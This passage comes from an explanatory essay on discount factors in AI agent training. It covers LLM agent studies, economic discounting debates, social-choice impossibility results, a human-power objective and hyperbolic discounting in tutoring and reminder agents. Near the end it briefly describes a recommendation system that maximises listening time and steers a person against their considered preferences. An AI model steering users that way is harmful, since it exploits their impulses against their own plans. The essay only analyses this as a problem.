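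Some researchers do discount, usually to make agents finish sooner. In *GEM* (2025), a model had to guess a number between 1 and 50 and learned after each guess whether the answer was higher or lower. Smaller values of γ led it towards repeatedly halving the range, which is the fastest strategy. Ayoub and colleagues discounted only a model's reasoning tokens, which shortened its answers to mathematics problems while preserving accuracy. They also show that if γ is too low, a quick attempt with a lower chance of success can score better than a slower one that always works.

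Ma, Zhu and colleagues found this kind of loss in practice in *ProCredit* (2026). They trained agents to complete tasks across several apps, such as changing one alarm and switching off the others, and compared γ = 1 with γ = 0.95 per turn. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed in the standard test set.

| Model size (parameters) | γ = 1 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 71.5% | 68.5% |
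| 9 billion | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| 35 billion | 78.7% | 65.1% |

Ma and colleagues call the effect a "length tax". When a successful attempt takes more turns, its early turns get less credit, so the agent learns to take fewer turns. The losses were mainly in medium and hard tasks, where the agent skipped steps it needed. In those tasks, the reward came at the end of the same episode and was for the agent's own task. Benefits to other people that come much later would lose far more weight at the same γ.

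Ma and colleagues can use γ = 1 because they limit the number of turns, so the rewards cannot add up to infinity. The limit also excludes from the total everything that happens after the last turn.

Longer episodes can restore some of the weight that a discount factor takes away from later wellbeing. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, describe how training episodes for language models grew from one answer to many turns, and extend them to a sequence of tasks in the same environment. Between tasks, the agent writes notes for later use. The return for each task is the average of the rewards for that task and the later ones, so each later task counts as much as the current one.

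In one game, the agent had to cross a frozen lake using four buttons whose directions it did not know at first. After training on sequences of tasks, its success rate rose from 18% to 45% on the first task and from 28% to 76% on the fourth, where it could use its notes. This is good evidence that agents can learn to prepare for later tasks when the episode includes them. But the agent was rewarded only for its own tasks, and anything after the last task still had a weight of zero.

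If a tutoring model were trained on single answers, each episode would end when the model answered the pupil's fraction problem. The return would then not depend on whether the pupil can do fractions alone by the summer, whatever the value of γ, unless the score for the answer included a prediction of that.

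## Choosing a discount factor or doing without one

Most language-model training can set γ to 1 because every episode ends after a limited number of steps. A designer who wants the reward to cover a pupil's next thirty years, or people not yet born, has no such natural limit and must decide whether to discount. Some reasons for discounting are only that it makes the calculation easier. Only reasons that concern the future itself can justify giving people's later wellbeing less weight.

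### Discounting to make training work

An agent that earns rewards forever can have an infinite return, and it cannot choose between two policies if both returns are infinite. If the discount factor γ is below 1 and the agent earns at most R points per step, the return cannot exceed R/(1−γ).

Discounting also helps training converge. Many methods start with a rough value function and improve it through repeated updates. Each update reduces the largest remaining error to at most γ times its previous size. Reducing the error to 1% of its original size takes up to 459 updates at γ = 0.99 and up to about 46,000 at γ = 0.9999.

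Long-range estimates are also noisy. Wang, Pan and colleagues explain in *AdaGamma* (2026) that discounting shortens the span over which estimation errors build up, so the estimates vary less but leave out more of the future. They distinguish designers whose objective is a discounted return from those who want an undiscounted return and treat γ as a setting of the learning method, lowering it only to estimate that return.

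None of this makes anyone's later wellbeing less important, so a designer who lowers γ for these reasons should still compare the trained policies over the whole period that matters.

### Hazards and growing wealth

In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) trace discounting in biology, economics and machine learning to three origins: impatience, the risk of never collecting a later reward, and a standard of value that changes over time, as money does with inflation.

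The risk that a benefit never arrives does justify a lower weight. If that risk is 1% per step, multiplying the benefit's value by 0.99 for each step gives its expected value. But γ = 0.99 with daily steps would then imply a 97% chance that the future ends within a year, which is implausible for a pupil's life.

Whose future is at risk also matters. If the company that owns the first worker in the workshop may scrap it tomorrow, the second worker will still need the key. Heitzig and Potham suggest including the chance that the agent fails in its world model. This gives the agent a reason to leave people able to manage without it, whereas discounting would only make it care less about what happens after it fails. Other hazards belong in the model too, because they act over different timescales. Milk spoils within days, while a bridge can stand for a century. If the model already includes a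 hazard, accounting for it in γ as well counts it twice.

The same goes for uncertain predictions. If an agent cannot tell whether an action will help or harm someone in fifty years, the action's expected effect on that person is already close to zero without discounting.

Growing wealth is a reason to discount goods. As Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, points out, the discount rate for money can differ from the rate for utility, because an extra pound is worth less to someone who has more of them. Suppose that consumption grows at rate g, and that each 1% rise in consumption lowers the benefit of an extra pound by μ%. An extra pound in year t then brings e^(−μgt) times as much wellbeing as a pound today. If wellbeing itself also loses weight at a rate δ, the pound's total weight is e^(−(δ + μg)t). Economists call the resulting discount rate for goods the Ramsey formula:

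r = δ + μg

Only δ applies to wellbeing. With μ = 1 and growth of 2% a year, a pound is worth half as much to someone 35 years from now because that person is twice as rich. A reward that measures people's wellbeing already accounts for this. If people are getting poorer, g is negative, and later goods should count for more.

Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) describes the British government's version of this formula, which has a separate term for catastrophes. The Treasury's rate is 3.5% a year, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference (valuing a benefit less only because it comes later), 1% for catastrophes and similar risks, and 2% for growth. Only the first two, which total 1.5%, apply to wellbeing, so a designer who copied the 3.5% into a reward for wellbeing would discount more than twice as fast as the Treasury's reasoning justifies.

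The best-known dispute over these numbers concerns climate change. In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern rejected impatience as a reason to discount and set δ at 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity does not survive. William Nordhaus used 1.5%.

| | δ | μ | g | r | Weight of wellbeing in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.90 |
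| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 0.22 |

About two thirds of the gap between the two values of r comes from the growth term, which a reward for wellbeing leaves out. The rest comes from δ, and it determines whether a person living a century from now counts nearly as much as a person today or less than a quarter as much. With yearly steps, the two values of δ correspond to a γ of 0.999 and 0.985. With daily steps, they correspond to about 0.999997 and 0.99996, so even Nordhaus's rate discounts the future far less per step than the usual γ of 0.99.

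### The debate on pure time preference

In a paper, Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. In an earlier private talk to a Cambridge society, he said that the end of the world has almost no present value at compound discount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favours the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was giving his personal discount rate in the talk and a public one in the paper. An agent whose actions affect many people needs a public discount rate.

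In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space. He noted that at a 5% discount rate, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. He accepted that later effects are often less certain and that later people may be richer, but replied that these differences correlate only roughly with time. A designer who wants to account for uncertainty or wealth should therefore build it into the reward or the model directly.

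The strongest case for discounting is that without it, the future can demand almost everything from the present. Ramsey's own rule shows this. A community that doesn't discount should save until

savings × marginal utility of money = highest attainable utility − present utility

In Ramsey's example, a family has a utility of 3 if it spends £200 a year and 8 at the highest attainable level, a gap of 5. If it earns £500 and spends £200, it saves £300. An extra pound of spending is worth about 1/60 at that level, so the savings multiplied by the value of an extra pound also equal 5, as his rule requires. Under the rule, the family should save 60% of its income, which Ramsey admitted is far more than anyone would normally suggest.

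Nordhaus made a similar objection to Stern. Suppose a flaw in the climate will permanently reduce consumption by 0.1% starting in 2200. With Stern's settings, the world should give up 56% of one year's consumption now to prevent it. Raising δ to 1.5% reduces this to about 0.4%. An agent with a very low discount rate could likewise impose large losses on present users for a small but permanent improvement, and its forecast of that improvement might be wrong.

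Nordhaus also argued that the discount rate should fit how people actually save and invest. But savings and investments mostly reflect how living people treat their own and their families' futures, and people not yet born have no say in them.

Another defence of discounting appeals to special ties. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, object that Stern ignored agent-relative ethics, a tradition going back to David Hume on which people may care more about those closer to them. They think this view probably matches public attitudes around the world. Special ties give a parent good reason to put their own child first, but they are a poor basis for choosing γ. Discounting by date gives a stranger today more weight than a stranger in fifty years, even though the parent has no closer tie to today's stranger. It also lowers the weight of the parent's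 own child in twenty years.

A designer can also avoid demanding excessive sacrifice without discounting. Parfit's answer to this problem was that there may be a limit to what any generation must give up. If the designer sets such a limit directly, the agent will still prevent a distant disaster when doing so requires almost no sacrifice, whereas an agent that discounts the future might not.

The growth term can also reduce the burden on the present generation. In a special case that Ramsey works out, a community should save a share (i − δ)/(μi) of its investment income, where i is the interest rate. At i = 4%, δ = 0 and μ = 2, the share is 50%. Raising δ to 1.5% lowers it to 31%. Raising μ to 4 while keeping δ at 0 lowers it to 25% and still gives later wellbeing full weight. In that case, the present generation gives up less because it is poorer than later ones.

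### A future without end

Some arguments for discounting make no claim about who matters. In 1960, the economist Tjalling Koopmans considered rankings of endless streams of consumption that change smoothly, take account of the first period, and keep two streams in the same order when both are delayed by one period and given the same new first period. He proved that under conditions of this kind, the ranking must be impatient about at least some streams. Adding the condition that periods do not affect one another's value leads to the usual discounted sum. According to *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019), this was the first derivation of discounted utility from axioms.

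Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that equal treatment causes the trouble. Consider two requirements for ranking endless sequences of generations:

- Swapping the wellbeing of two generations makes no difference.
- Making one generation better off and none worse off is an improvement.

Diamond proved that no complete ranking can meet both requirements if it must also be continuous, so that very small changes to everyone's wellbeing cannot abruptly reverse it. In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity and showed that a rule that gives each sequence a number still cannot meet both, even if every life is simply good or bad.

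Their short proof assumes that such a rule exists and assigns each generation a different fraction between 0 and 1, so that every such fraction is used. For each number x between 0 and 1, there is a possible future in which the generations with fractions below x have good lives and the others have bad ones. Changing one generation's lives from bad to good must raise the score, so each x has a gap between its original and improved scores. If y is larger than x, infinitely many more generations have good lives in the y-future. The improved x-future is therefore still worse than the original y-future, after at most one swap of two generations' lives, which doesn't change the score. This means the gaps for x and y cannot overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, so each number between 0 and 1 would need a different fraction. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so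 the rule cannot exist.

If rewards are bounded, a discount factor below one keeps the return finite even when the agent runs forever, so a designer can compare policies by their returns. This is a weak reason to discount wellbeing in the next century. If the agent's effects end after a known number of steps, an undiscounted sum is also finite, and it gives wellbeing at every step equal weight.

### Fixed horizons, averages and limits

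The simplest alternative to discounting is to count every step equally up to a fixed date, which has to be later than any effect the designer cares about.

A horizon that moves forward with the agent can instead lead it to postpone a reward forever. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes an agent that can collect a single reward, worth (k−1)/k if it acts in step k. If it always looks two steps ahead, it plans to wait once and then act, because the reward will be slightly larger. At the next step it makes the same plan again, so it never acts.

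Average reward, the long-run average per step, does not require choosing a date. It treats all generations equally but fails the second requirement, because no harm of finite length can change the average. If somebody loses 100 points a day for ten years, the average over N days falls by 365,000/N, which approaches zero as N grows. Hutter points out that losing an arm is irreversible, but even that loss ends when the person dies. An agent with this objective has no reason to prevent the loss unless it also affects everyone who comes later, forever.

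Such harms still count under Blackwell optimality. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is the best policy for every γ between some threshold and 1. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, recall the classical result that such a policy exists when there are finitely many states and actions. The values of γ then divide into a finite number of ranges, each with its own best policy, and the policy for the range nearest 1 is Blackwell optimal.

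In the earlier example of an action that gains one point now and takes 100 points from somebody later, the agent refrains if γ is above 0.9954 when the harm is 1,000 steps away, and above 0.9987 when it is 3,650 steps away. Refraining is therefore Blackwell optimal at either delay. But the threshold depends on the problem, and the designer may not know it in advance.

With infinitely many states, there may be no such policy. In Hutter's example, the best time to act is around step 10 at γ = 0.99 and around step 100 at γ = 0.9999, and it keeps getting later as γ approaches 1. Pitera and Stettner show that the classical result does not directly apply to objectives that penalise risk, because the best discounted policy may change from step to step.

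Blackwell optimality also brings back Ramsey's problem in an extreme form. Once γ is above 0.999999999, a permanent gain of 0.001 points per step outweighs a one-time loss of a million points. A designer who uses this criterion would need a separate limit on what the agent may take from people now.

### Discount rates that vary

A designer who is unsure of the right rate could average the weights that different rates give. If rates of 0.1% and 1.5% a year are equally likely, wellbeing in 100 years has an average weight of about 0.56, equivalent to a constant rate of 0.57%. In 1,000 years, the average weight is 0.18, equivalent to a constant rate of only 0.17%, because the weight under the higher rate is almost zero. Such uncertainty is one argument for a declining rate. The British government's 3.5% discount rate also falls for effects more than 30 years away, according to Oxera.

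Ramsey noted that if the discount rate is higher for the first fifty years, people in 1928 compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, but people in 2000 compare them at the higher one. An agent that restarts this schedule every day lacks dynamic consistency, because it will abandon earlier plans even if nothing unexpected has happened.

Hutter solves this by attaching the weights to dates instead of delays, so the agent always ranks the same two dates in the same way. If step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), half of the remaining weight at step k falls within the next k steps, so the agent looks further ahead the longer it runs. After 100 daily steps, it gives an effect ten years away about 0.0007 times the weight of an immediate one. After ten years, it gives an effect another ten years away about a quarter of the weight of an immediate one. This is consistent but hard to defend ethically,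 since how much a later person counts depends on when somebody switched the agent on.

The discount factor can also depend on the state and action. Pitis derives this form from seven axioms, including dynamic consistency, and allows the factor to exceed 1 for some states and actions as long as the agent discounts in the long run. In one example, someone walks forever along one of three paths on a cliff and can jump down to a lower path but never climb back up. The low, middle and high paths have utilities of 100, 0 and 50. No fixed γ with one state per path can reproduce both these utilities and those of the best routes. At γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the best routes would give the high path −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

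With a state-dependent discount factor, a designer can treat a dangerous stretch of road differently from a safe one, but should not simply let training set the factor. Wang and colleagues allowed a learned factor to vary between 0.900 and 0.999. When they trained it to reduce prediction errors, it could do so by falling, which gives estimates of the future less weight. One such method settled at an average of 0.9000, the lowest value allowed, in all three test environments. They avoided this by fitting the factor to rewards over several steps, with a separate reference discount. In a simulated navigation task, their agent then earned slightly more reward than one with a fixed γ and reduced its average safety cost from 52.5 to 29.4, though results varied widely between runs. This shows that a varying factor can improve training, but not that the learned values are the right weights for people's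 wellbeing.

### Separate factors for people and for the agent

Heitzig and Potham use two discount factors in their measure of human power. One of them, γ_h, reduces a person's capability for goals that take longer to reach. With ζ = 2, the formula for individual power squares capabilities, which doubles the discount rate. At γ_h = 0.99, a goal that a person is certain to reach in 100 steps has a capability of 0.37 and adds 0.13 to the sum. With daily steps, the chance to finish a medical degree adds practically nothing until the student is close to graduating.

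The second factor, γ_r, reduces the weight of later states for the agent. Write D(s) for the total disempowerment from state s onward. The long-term measure is L(s) = −log₂ D(s), and in the version that allows step-by-step calculation,

D(s) = 2^(−η·P(s)) + γ_r × (expected D in the next state)

Here P is everyone's combined power at that moment, and η sets how much extra weight the agent gives to moments when people have little power. In a terminal state, the second term disappears. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to D^(−β), using the expected D in the next state. A larger β makes the agent favour the best action more strongly.

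Heitzig and Potham assume that every course of events ends, so they do not need γ_r to keep the sum finite. They still require γ_r to be below 1 because of an axiom they call impatience, a form of pure time preference under which moving power to an earlier step is always an improvement.

They nevertheless claim that delays don't change the agent's choices, because a delay shifts the logarithm by the same amount for every action, and that this discourages disempowerment in the far future too. But each state during the delay adds its own term, and these terms make the options look more alike. The claim would be true if a delay only multiplied D by a power of γ_r.

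For example, suppose that one person has one bit of power and that η = ξ = 1, so each step adds 1/2 to D. A harmful action takes away that bit permanently after T steps, and each later step then adds 1. A careful action preserves it. If the future is very long and γ_r = 0.99, D is 50 for the careful action and 50 + 50 × 0.99^T for the harmful one. With β = 10 and only these two actions, the results are:

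| Delay before the harm | Ratio of the two values of D | Chance that the agent chooses the careful action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 2.00 | 99.9% |
| 69 steps | 1.50 | 98.3% |
| 100 steps | 1.37 | 95.8% |
| 365 steps | 1.03 | 56.3% |
| 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 50.0% |

Not every row matches the first, so the claim does not hold. The agent is practically indifferent to a permanent loss that begins 1,000 steps from now. Raising η to 10 postpones this indifference by about 690 steps but does not prevent it.

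Under the formula, the agent's choice stays the same if everyone's capability for every goal falls by the same factor in every state, because D then changes by the same factor for every action. This narrower invariance applies to a uniform reduction in what people can achieve, not to a delay in the agent's effects.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledged in the 2025 version that their agent might shift power from one time to another, and left open whether that would be undesirable. They also propose a constraint that would forbid actions after which D is higher than if human power stayed constant. In the example, this constraint would still allow the person to permanently lose their only bit after 1,000 steps in exchange for an extra 0.006 bits during a single step now.

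The added terms also make a longer future look worse to the agent, which prefers a lower D. With γ_r = 0.99, D would be 1 if history ended now in a terminal state where the person has no choice, and 50 if it continued for a very long time with the person at one bit of power. The agent would therefore favour the ending, and would favour continuing only if the person had more than about 6.6 bits. The designer can prevent this by giving every possible course of events the same number of steps, with zero power after a death.

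When all futures have the same length, the designer could also drop the impatience axiom and set γ_r = 1. If the person loses their only bit for 200 of 1,000 steps, D then rises from 500 to 600 whether the loss comes at the start or the end, so the agent has the same reason to prevent it in either case.

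## Serving people whose time preferences differ

The people an agent serves often have different time preferences. One owner of a business may want profits paid out now, while another wants to invest them. Whether impatience deserves any weight is an ethical question. If a designer decides to respect it, the agent needs a rule for combining different discount factors. Adding up everyone's discounted rewards can lead the agent to put off the same task forever.

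### Work and play

Pitis, who devised the example of the three cliff paths, published another example in 2023. In it, an agent has two objectives, which can stand for two people. Each day, the agent chooses between play and work. A day of play is worth 0.5 to the first person, whose discount factor is 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3 to the second person, whose discount factor is 0.9. The agent adds the two people's returns with equal weights.

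| Plan | First person's return | Second person's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70 | 3.20 |

Playing once and then working is the best plan, since a second day of play would lower the total to 3.18. But if the agent makes a new plan every morning, it faces the same situation each time and again decides to play today and start work tomorrow. It never starts work, so the total is 1.00, the lowest of the three.

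A fixed rule that ignores the date does better but cannot reach 3.20. An agent that plays with probability p every day gets p + 3(1 − p), which is highest, at 3, when it always works.

### Why one discount factor cannot serve both

The problem comes from a conflict between conditions that each look reasonable:

- The agent and the people it serves all rank gambles as classical utility theory requires, for example without cycles.
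- Preferences about the future depend on the current state and not on how it came about.
- Two plans that produce the same course of events are equally good, even if they differ in what the agent would do in situations that never arise.
- Events far enough in the future make almost no difference.
- Preferences are dynamically consistent, so the best plan for tomorrow is still the best one when tomorrow comes.
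- If nobody minds which of two plans the agent follows, neither does the agent. If somebody prefers one plan and nobody prefers the other, the agent prefers it too.

The last condition is a version of the Pareto principle. In 1955, Harsanyi combined it with the first condition. He showed that if the group's ranking of gambles and each person's ranking obey classical utility theory, and the group is indifferent whenever everyone in it is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. The Pareto condition means that the group's utility can depend only on how well each person does. Utility theory means that a 50% chance of each of two outcomes has a utility exactly halfway between theirs, for each person and for the group. Only a weighted sum plus a constant satisfies both. The theorem does not determine what the weights should be.

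The conflict appears when the agent compares the same two plans today and tomorrow. Suppose that the plans begin with the same step. From tomorrow's point of view, the first plan is better by d₁ for the first person and by d₂ for the second, where either number can be negative. With weights w₁ and w₂, the agent will tomorrow prefer the first plan if

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ > 0

Today, each person's difference is one step further away, so the agent prefers the first plan if

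w₁γ₁d₁ + w₂γ₂d₂ > 0

Dynamic consistency requires these two tests to give the same result for every d₁ and d₂, which happens only if the second expression is the first multiplied by a single positive number γ. That number would have to equal both γ₁ and γ₂, so the two people must have the same discount factor unless one has a weight of zero.

In the example, the agent will choose between play and work tomorrow. Today it values play at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so it plans to work. Tomorrow it will value play at 0.5 and work at 0.3, so it will choose play.

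*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2023 result as showing that no Markovian reward can represent a combination of objectives with different time preferences. Economists found similar conflicts earlier. *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) shows that a group's preferences can meet a related set of conditions only if everyone has the same constant discount rate. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) concludes that any efficient way of combining different time preferences is inconsistent over time unless one person dictates the result.

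### Weights that change over time

The agent can be consistent if it stops ignoring the past. At each step, it multiplies each person's weight by that person's own discount factor:

new wᵢ = γᵢ × old wᵢ

In the example, both weights are 1 on the first day, and they are 0.5 and 0.9 on the second. On the second day, play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, the same values the agent gave them the day before. So it starts work as planned and gets the full 3.20.

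The agent's reward is non-Markovian if the state includes only the outside world, but becomes Markovian once the designer adds each person's current weight to the state. If everyone's discount factor is fixed, a step counter is enough, because the agent can compute the weights from it. If the discount factors depend on what happens along the way, the agent has to store a separate number for each person.

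Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, had already proved that a weighted sum is consistent over time only if its weights change in this way. They argue that Jackson and Yariv's result combines two requirements. Consistency means the group keeps to its plans, and time invariance means it would rank the same future streams the same way whatever the date. One person with a constant discount factor satisfies both, but a group of people with different factors must give up one.

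They also dispute Jackson and Yariv's laboratory evidence. Three quarters of the participants who made choices for a group were biased towards the present, and Jackson and Yariv classed fewer than 2% as consistent. However, the participants made only one-off choices, such as between 105 now and 160 a period later, and then between the same payments with both delayed by one period. To test consistency, the experimenters would have had to wait one period and ask again.

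Bahmani and colleagues illustrate the changing weights with a less artificial case. Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. If they expand it, each loses $1 million that year instead of earning $3 million, and earns $6 million a year afterwards. Alice's yearly discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, so Alice would expand immediately and Bob never would.

Waiting one more year costs Alice about $0.67 million and gains Bob about $1.67 million, as each would value it at the time of the decision. Bob's gain is 2.5 times Alice's loss, but his weight relative to hers halves every year, so the weighted ratio falls to 1.25 after one year and 0.625 after two. The best plan is therefore to wait exactly two years. Its total discounted value is about $14.1 million, compared with $13 million for expanding at once and $13.5 million for never expanding. An agent that made a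 new plan every year, starting from equal weights each time, would always plan to expand two years later and so would never expand.

Choosing at random can partly replace memory here. An agent that expands with probability 1/4 each year gets about $13.7 million on average, which is more than either fixed choice. (Bahmani and colleagues give the total correctly but state the probability the wrong way round.)

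The same reasoning applies to larger problems. Bahmani and colleagues prove that after some number of steps, the best plan is always the one the most patient person would choose, with the next most patient breaking any ties. Before then, the agent may make exceptions for the others. This period lasts longer when two people's discount factors are close. With factors of 0.99 and 0.98, a gain to the less patient person that is 2.5 times the other's loss would stop justifying an exception after 91 steps.

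When discount factors are not extremely close together, the time needed to find the best plan that uses a step counter grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Finding the best plan without memory is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known for all cases, and that plan may be worse than the one with a step counter.

Another approach abandons the discounted sum. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) studies choices in which a benefit arrives at an uncertain time, such as picking research projects with different possible completion dates. Suppose a project is equally likely to finish now or in ten years. Somebody with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 would find this as good as a certain finish after about 3.7 years, and for somebody with a factor of 0.5 the equivalent is about one year. The paper shows that a group can average these equivalent dates, here to about 2.4 years,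 so that no single member dictates the group's ranking and the ranking stays the same when every date shifts equally. This helps with choosing between completion dates, but it does not directly determine how an agent should divide its days between work and play.

### Whose plan the agent keeps

Under the changing weights, the patient person's share of the total weight grows from 50% at the start to 64% after one day of work and play, 95% after five days and 99.7% after ten. The impatient person gets what they want early and has almost no influence later.

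Whether that is fair depends on who is in the group. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A planner divides the money equally, and ten years later Ada has spent much more of hers. A time-invariant planner would now give some of Bertha's savings to Ada, because only the future counts and the twins' claims on it are equal. A consistent planner would leave the savings alone. Millner and Heal expect most people to find the transfer unfair to Bertha.

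They show that the changing weights have a natural interpretation. If wellbeing is summed over a person's whole life and discounted from the start, constant weights on the twins' lifetime totals produce the same choices as shrinking weights on their future wellbeing. Ada's influence falls because she has already experienced much of her lifetime total.

This defence is weaker if Ada never received more in the early years. Suppose the yearly discount factors are 0.90 for Ada and 0.95 for Bertha. After ten years, Ada's weight is 58% of Bertha's. If both then need an operation and the agent can arrange only one, it would choose Bertha unless Ada would benefit more than 1.7 times as much. It would do so even if Ada had gained nothing from her impatience in those ten years. A designer who cares about how well people's lives go, and not only about how they rank plans, has good reason to reject that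 result.

The argument also changes when new people arrive. In another of Millner and Heal's examples, a country finds an oil deposit that will last for generations, and the citizens of each generation decide how much to extract. Some want to leave a lot for later generations and others do not. Millner and Heal think time invariance probably describes such decisions better, because each generation decides by its own views. They do not claim it is the right standard, and for that they describe a sum of everyone's lifetime wellbeing, whenever they are born, with each person's discounting starting at birth. An impatient person born in a hundred years then begins with full weight, but would have almost none if everyone's discounting started when the agent did.

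Consistency also gives lasting power to whoever sets the weights first. If there were a new planner every morning who considered work and play equally important, a consistent agent would still follow only the first one. By day ten it would give play less than 1% of the weight, although every later planner would have chosen 50%. An agent that re-planned every morning would instead follow the latest planner and never do any work.

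A compromise, historical discounting, lets earlier planners keep some influence that fades with time. In a simple version, a planner from k days ago counts η^k times as much as today's, where η is between 0 and 1. The agent still needs only one stored number per person:

new wᵢ = 1 + η·γᵢ × old wᵢ

The 1 is today's planner, and the rest is what remains of the earlier ones. Applied to the example, this gives the following results:

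| η | What the agent does | Total by the first planner's standards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only today's planner counts) | Always plays | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | Always plays | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | Plays for 6 days, then works | 2.58 |
| 0.8 | Plays for 4 days, then works | 2.91 |
| 0.9 | Plays for 3 days, then works | 3.06 |
| 1 (all planners so far count equally) | Plays for 3 days, then works | 3.06 |
| Only the first planner counts | Plays for 1 day, then works | 3.20 |

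The agent eventually starts work if η is above 2/3, but it still breaks the first planner's plan. Historical discounting therefore reduces the harm from procrastination without restoring full consistency. The formula does not determine what η should be. A high η protects long projects from being abandoned halfway, but it also holds people to rules made by predecessors who could not have known their circumstances, and it prolongs any mistake the first planner made.

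### One person at different times

A single person can behave like a group with mixed discount factors. According to Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, behavioural research has overwhelmingly found that people discount hyperbolically. A reward t steps away has weight

1/(1 + kt)

where a larger k means more impatience. Unlike γ^t, this falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly.

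Suppose k is 0.1 per day, and someone can have either 60 points on a certain day or 100 points ten days later. Thirty days before the first date, the options are worth 60/4 = 15 and 100/5 = 20, so the person plans to wait for the 100. On the day itself, they are worth 60 and 100/2 = 50, so the person takes the 60. The preference reverses five days before the smaller reward. With a constant discount factor, the preference would never reverse, because a ten-day gap would always shrink the later reward by the same fraction.

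Averaging across group members with different discount rates gives a rate that falls with delay, just as averaging over uncertain rates does. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2016), in *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience*, prove that combining different discount functions of comparable kinds makes the group's impatience decline faster than that of the member whose impatience declines most slowly. The hyperbolic curve is an average of constant-rate curves. If the rate λ in e^(−λt) follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the average weight at delay t is 1/(1 + kt).

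*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) describes an agent that discounts in this way and reproduces human-like preference reversals. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that language models' own choices about money can also look hyperbolic. But knowing how people choose does not settle what an agent should do for them.

In the example with 60 and 100 points, there is a good case for helping the person wait. A month ahead, they want the 100, and they will probably be glad of it once it arrives. They prefer the 60 only during the few days when it is close. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reviews evidence that people's judgements in the moment differ systematically from those they make after reflection or after living with the consequences. There is also an economic argument for waiting. *The social discount rate* concludes that policymakers should be more patient than private citizens if people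 can come to regret having spent too much in the past.

The case is weaker when the choice will change what the person values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew considers decisions such as whether to have a child or emigrate. Someone may prefer to remain childless now but expect to value parenthood once they are a parent. Pettigrew proposes that people treat themselves as a collective of selves with different values, each with some claim on the decision. The later self then has no automatic authority, because the choice determines which later self will exist. Past selves can have a claim too, for example when years of sacrifice for a music career gave someone the options they have today.

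A pupil's homework is closer to the first case. In September, the pupil wants to learn fractions by the summer, but every evening asks for the answers. A tutor that gives equal weight each evening to tonight's relief and next summer's skill may give the answers all year, just as the re-planning agent plays forever. If the tutor remembers the September plan, it can offer a hint first. If the pupil decides in January to give up mathematics for music, their aim has changed, and the September plan should count for less.

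An agent that learns only from behaviour may never learn what the person planned. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models somebody who wants calm music while working but listens for longer to a favourite singer who distracts them. The person decides deliberately whether to start listening, but stops on impulse. If the music service maximises listening time, the person has to refuse the singer often enough that recommending calm music produces more listening. If they listen to the singer for 30 minutes at a time and to calm music for 20, they must refuse the singer more than a third of the time, and they lose some enjoyment with each refusal.

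Refusing is worthwhile only if the person looks far enough ahead. Shirali proves that below a critical horizon, the service steers the person instead. Even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to register disinterest, can make the necessary horizon much shorter. The result comes from a mathematical model and has not been tested on real users, but it suggests a simple remedy, which is to give people a way to say what they want that does not depend on what holds their attention.

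When someone asks for advice, the agent can also give it and leave the choice to them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a test in which a user must choose between immediate enjoyment and a clearly better long-term result. A response counts as aligned if it honestly recommends the long-term option "without lecturing".

### When an agent needs to model impatience

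Moore and colleagues studied an agent that helps someone reach a goal, such as doing their physiotherapy exercises when they could be watching television. The goal is worth more, but the distraction offers its reward sooner. At each step, the agent can leave the person alone or send a reminder that makes them more far-sighted for that step. If the agent doesn't send a reminder when one is needed, the person may never reach the goal, while an unnecessary reminder is only annoying.

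To decide when to send a reminder, the agent has to predict what the person will do without one. A hyperbolic model should predict this best, but it is expensive to compute because the usual step-by-step equations of reinforcement learning no longer hold. Moore and colleagues looked for a constant discount factor that would be good enough, and arrived at

γ_safe = 1/(1 + k)

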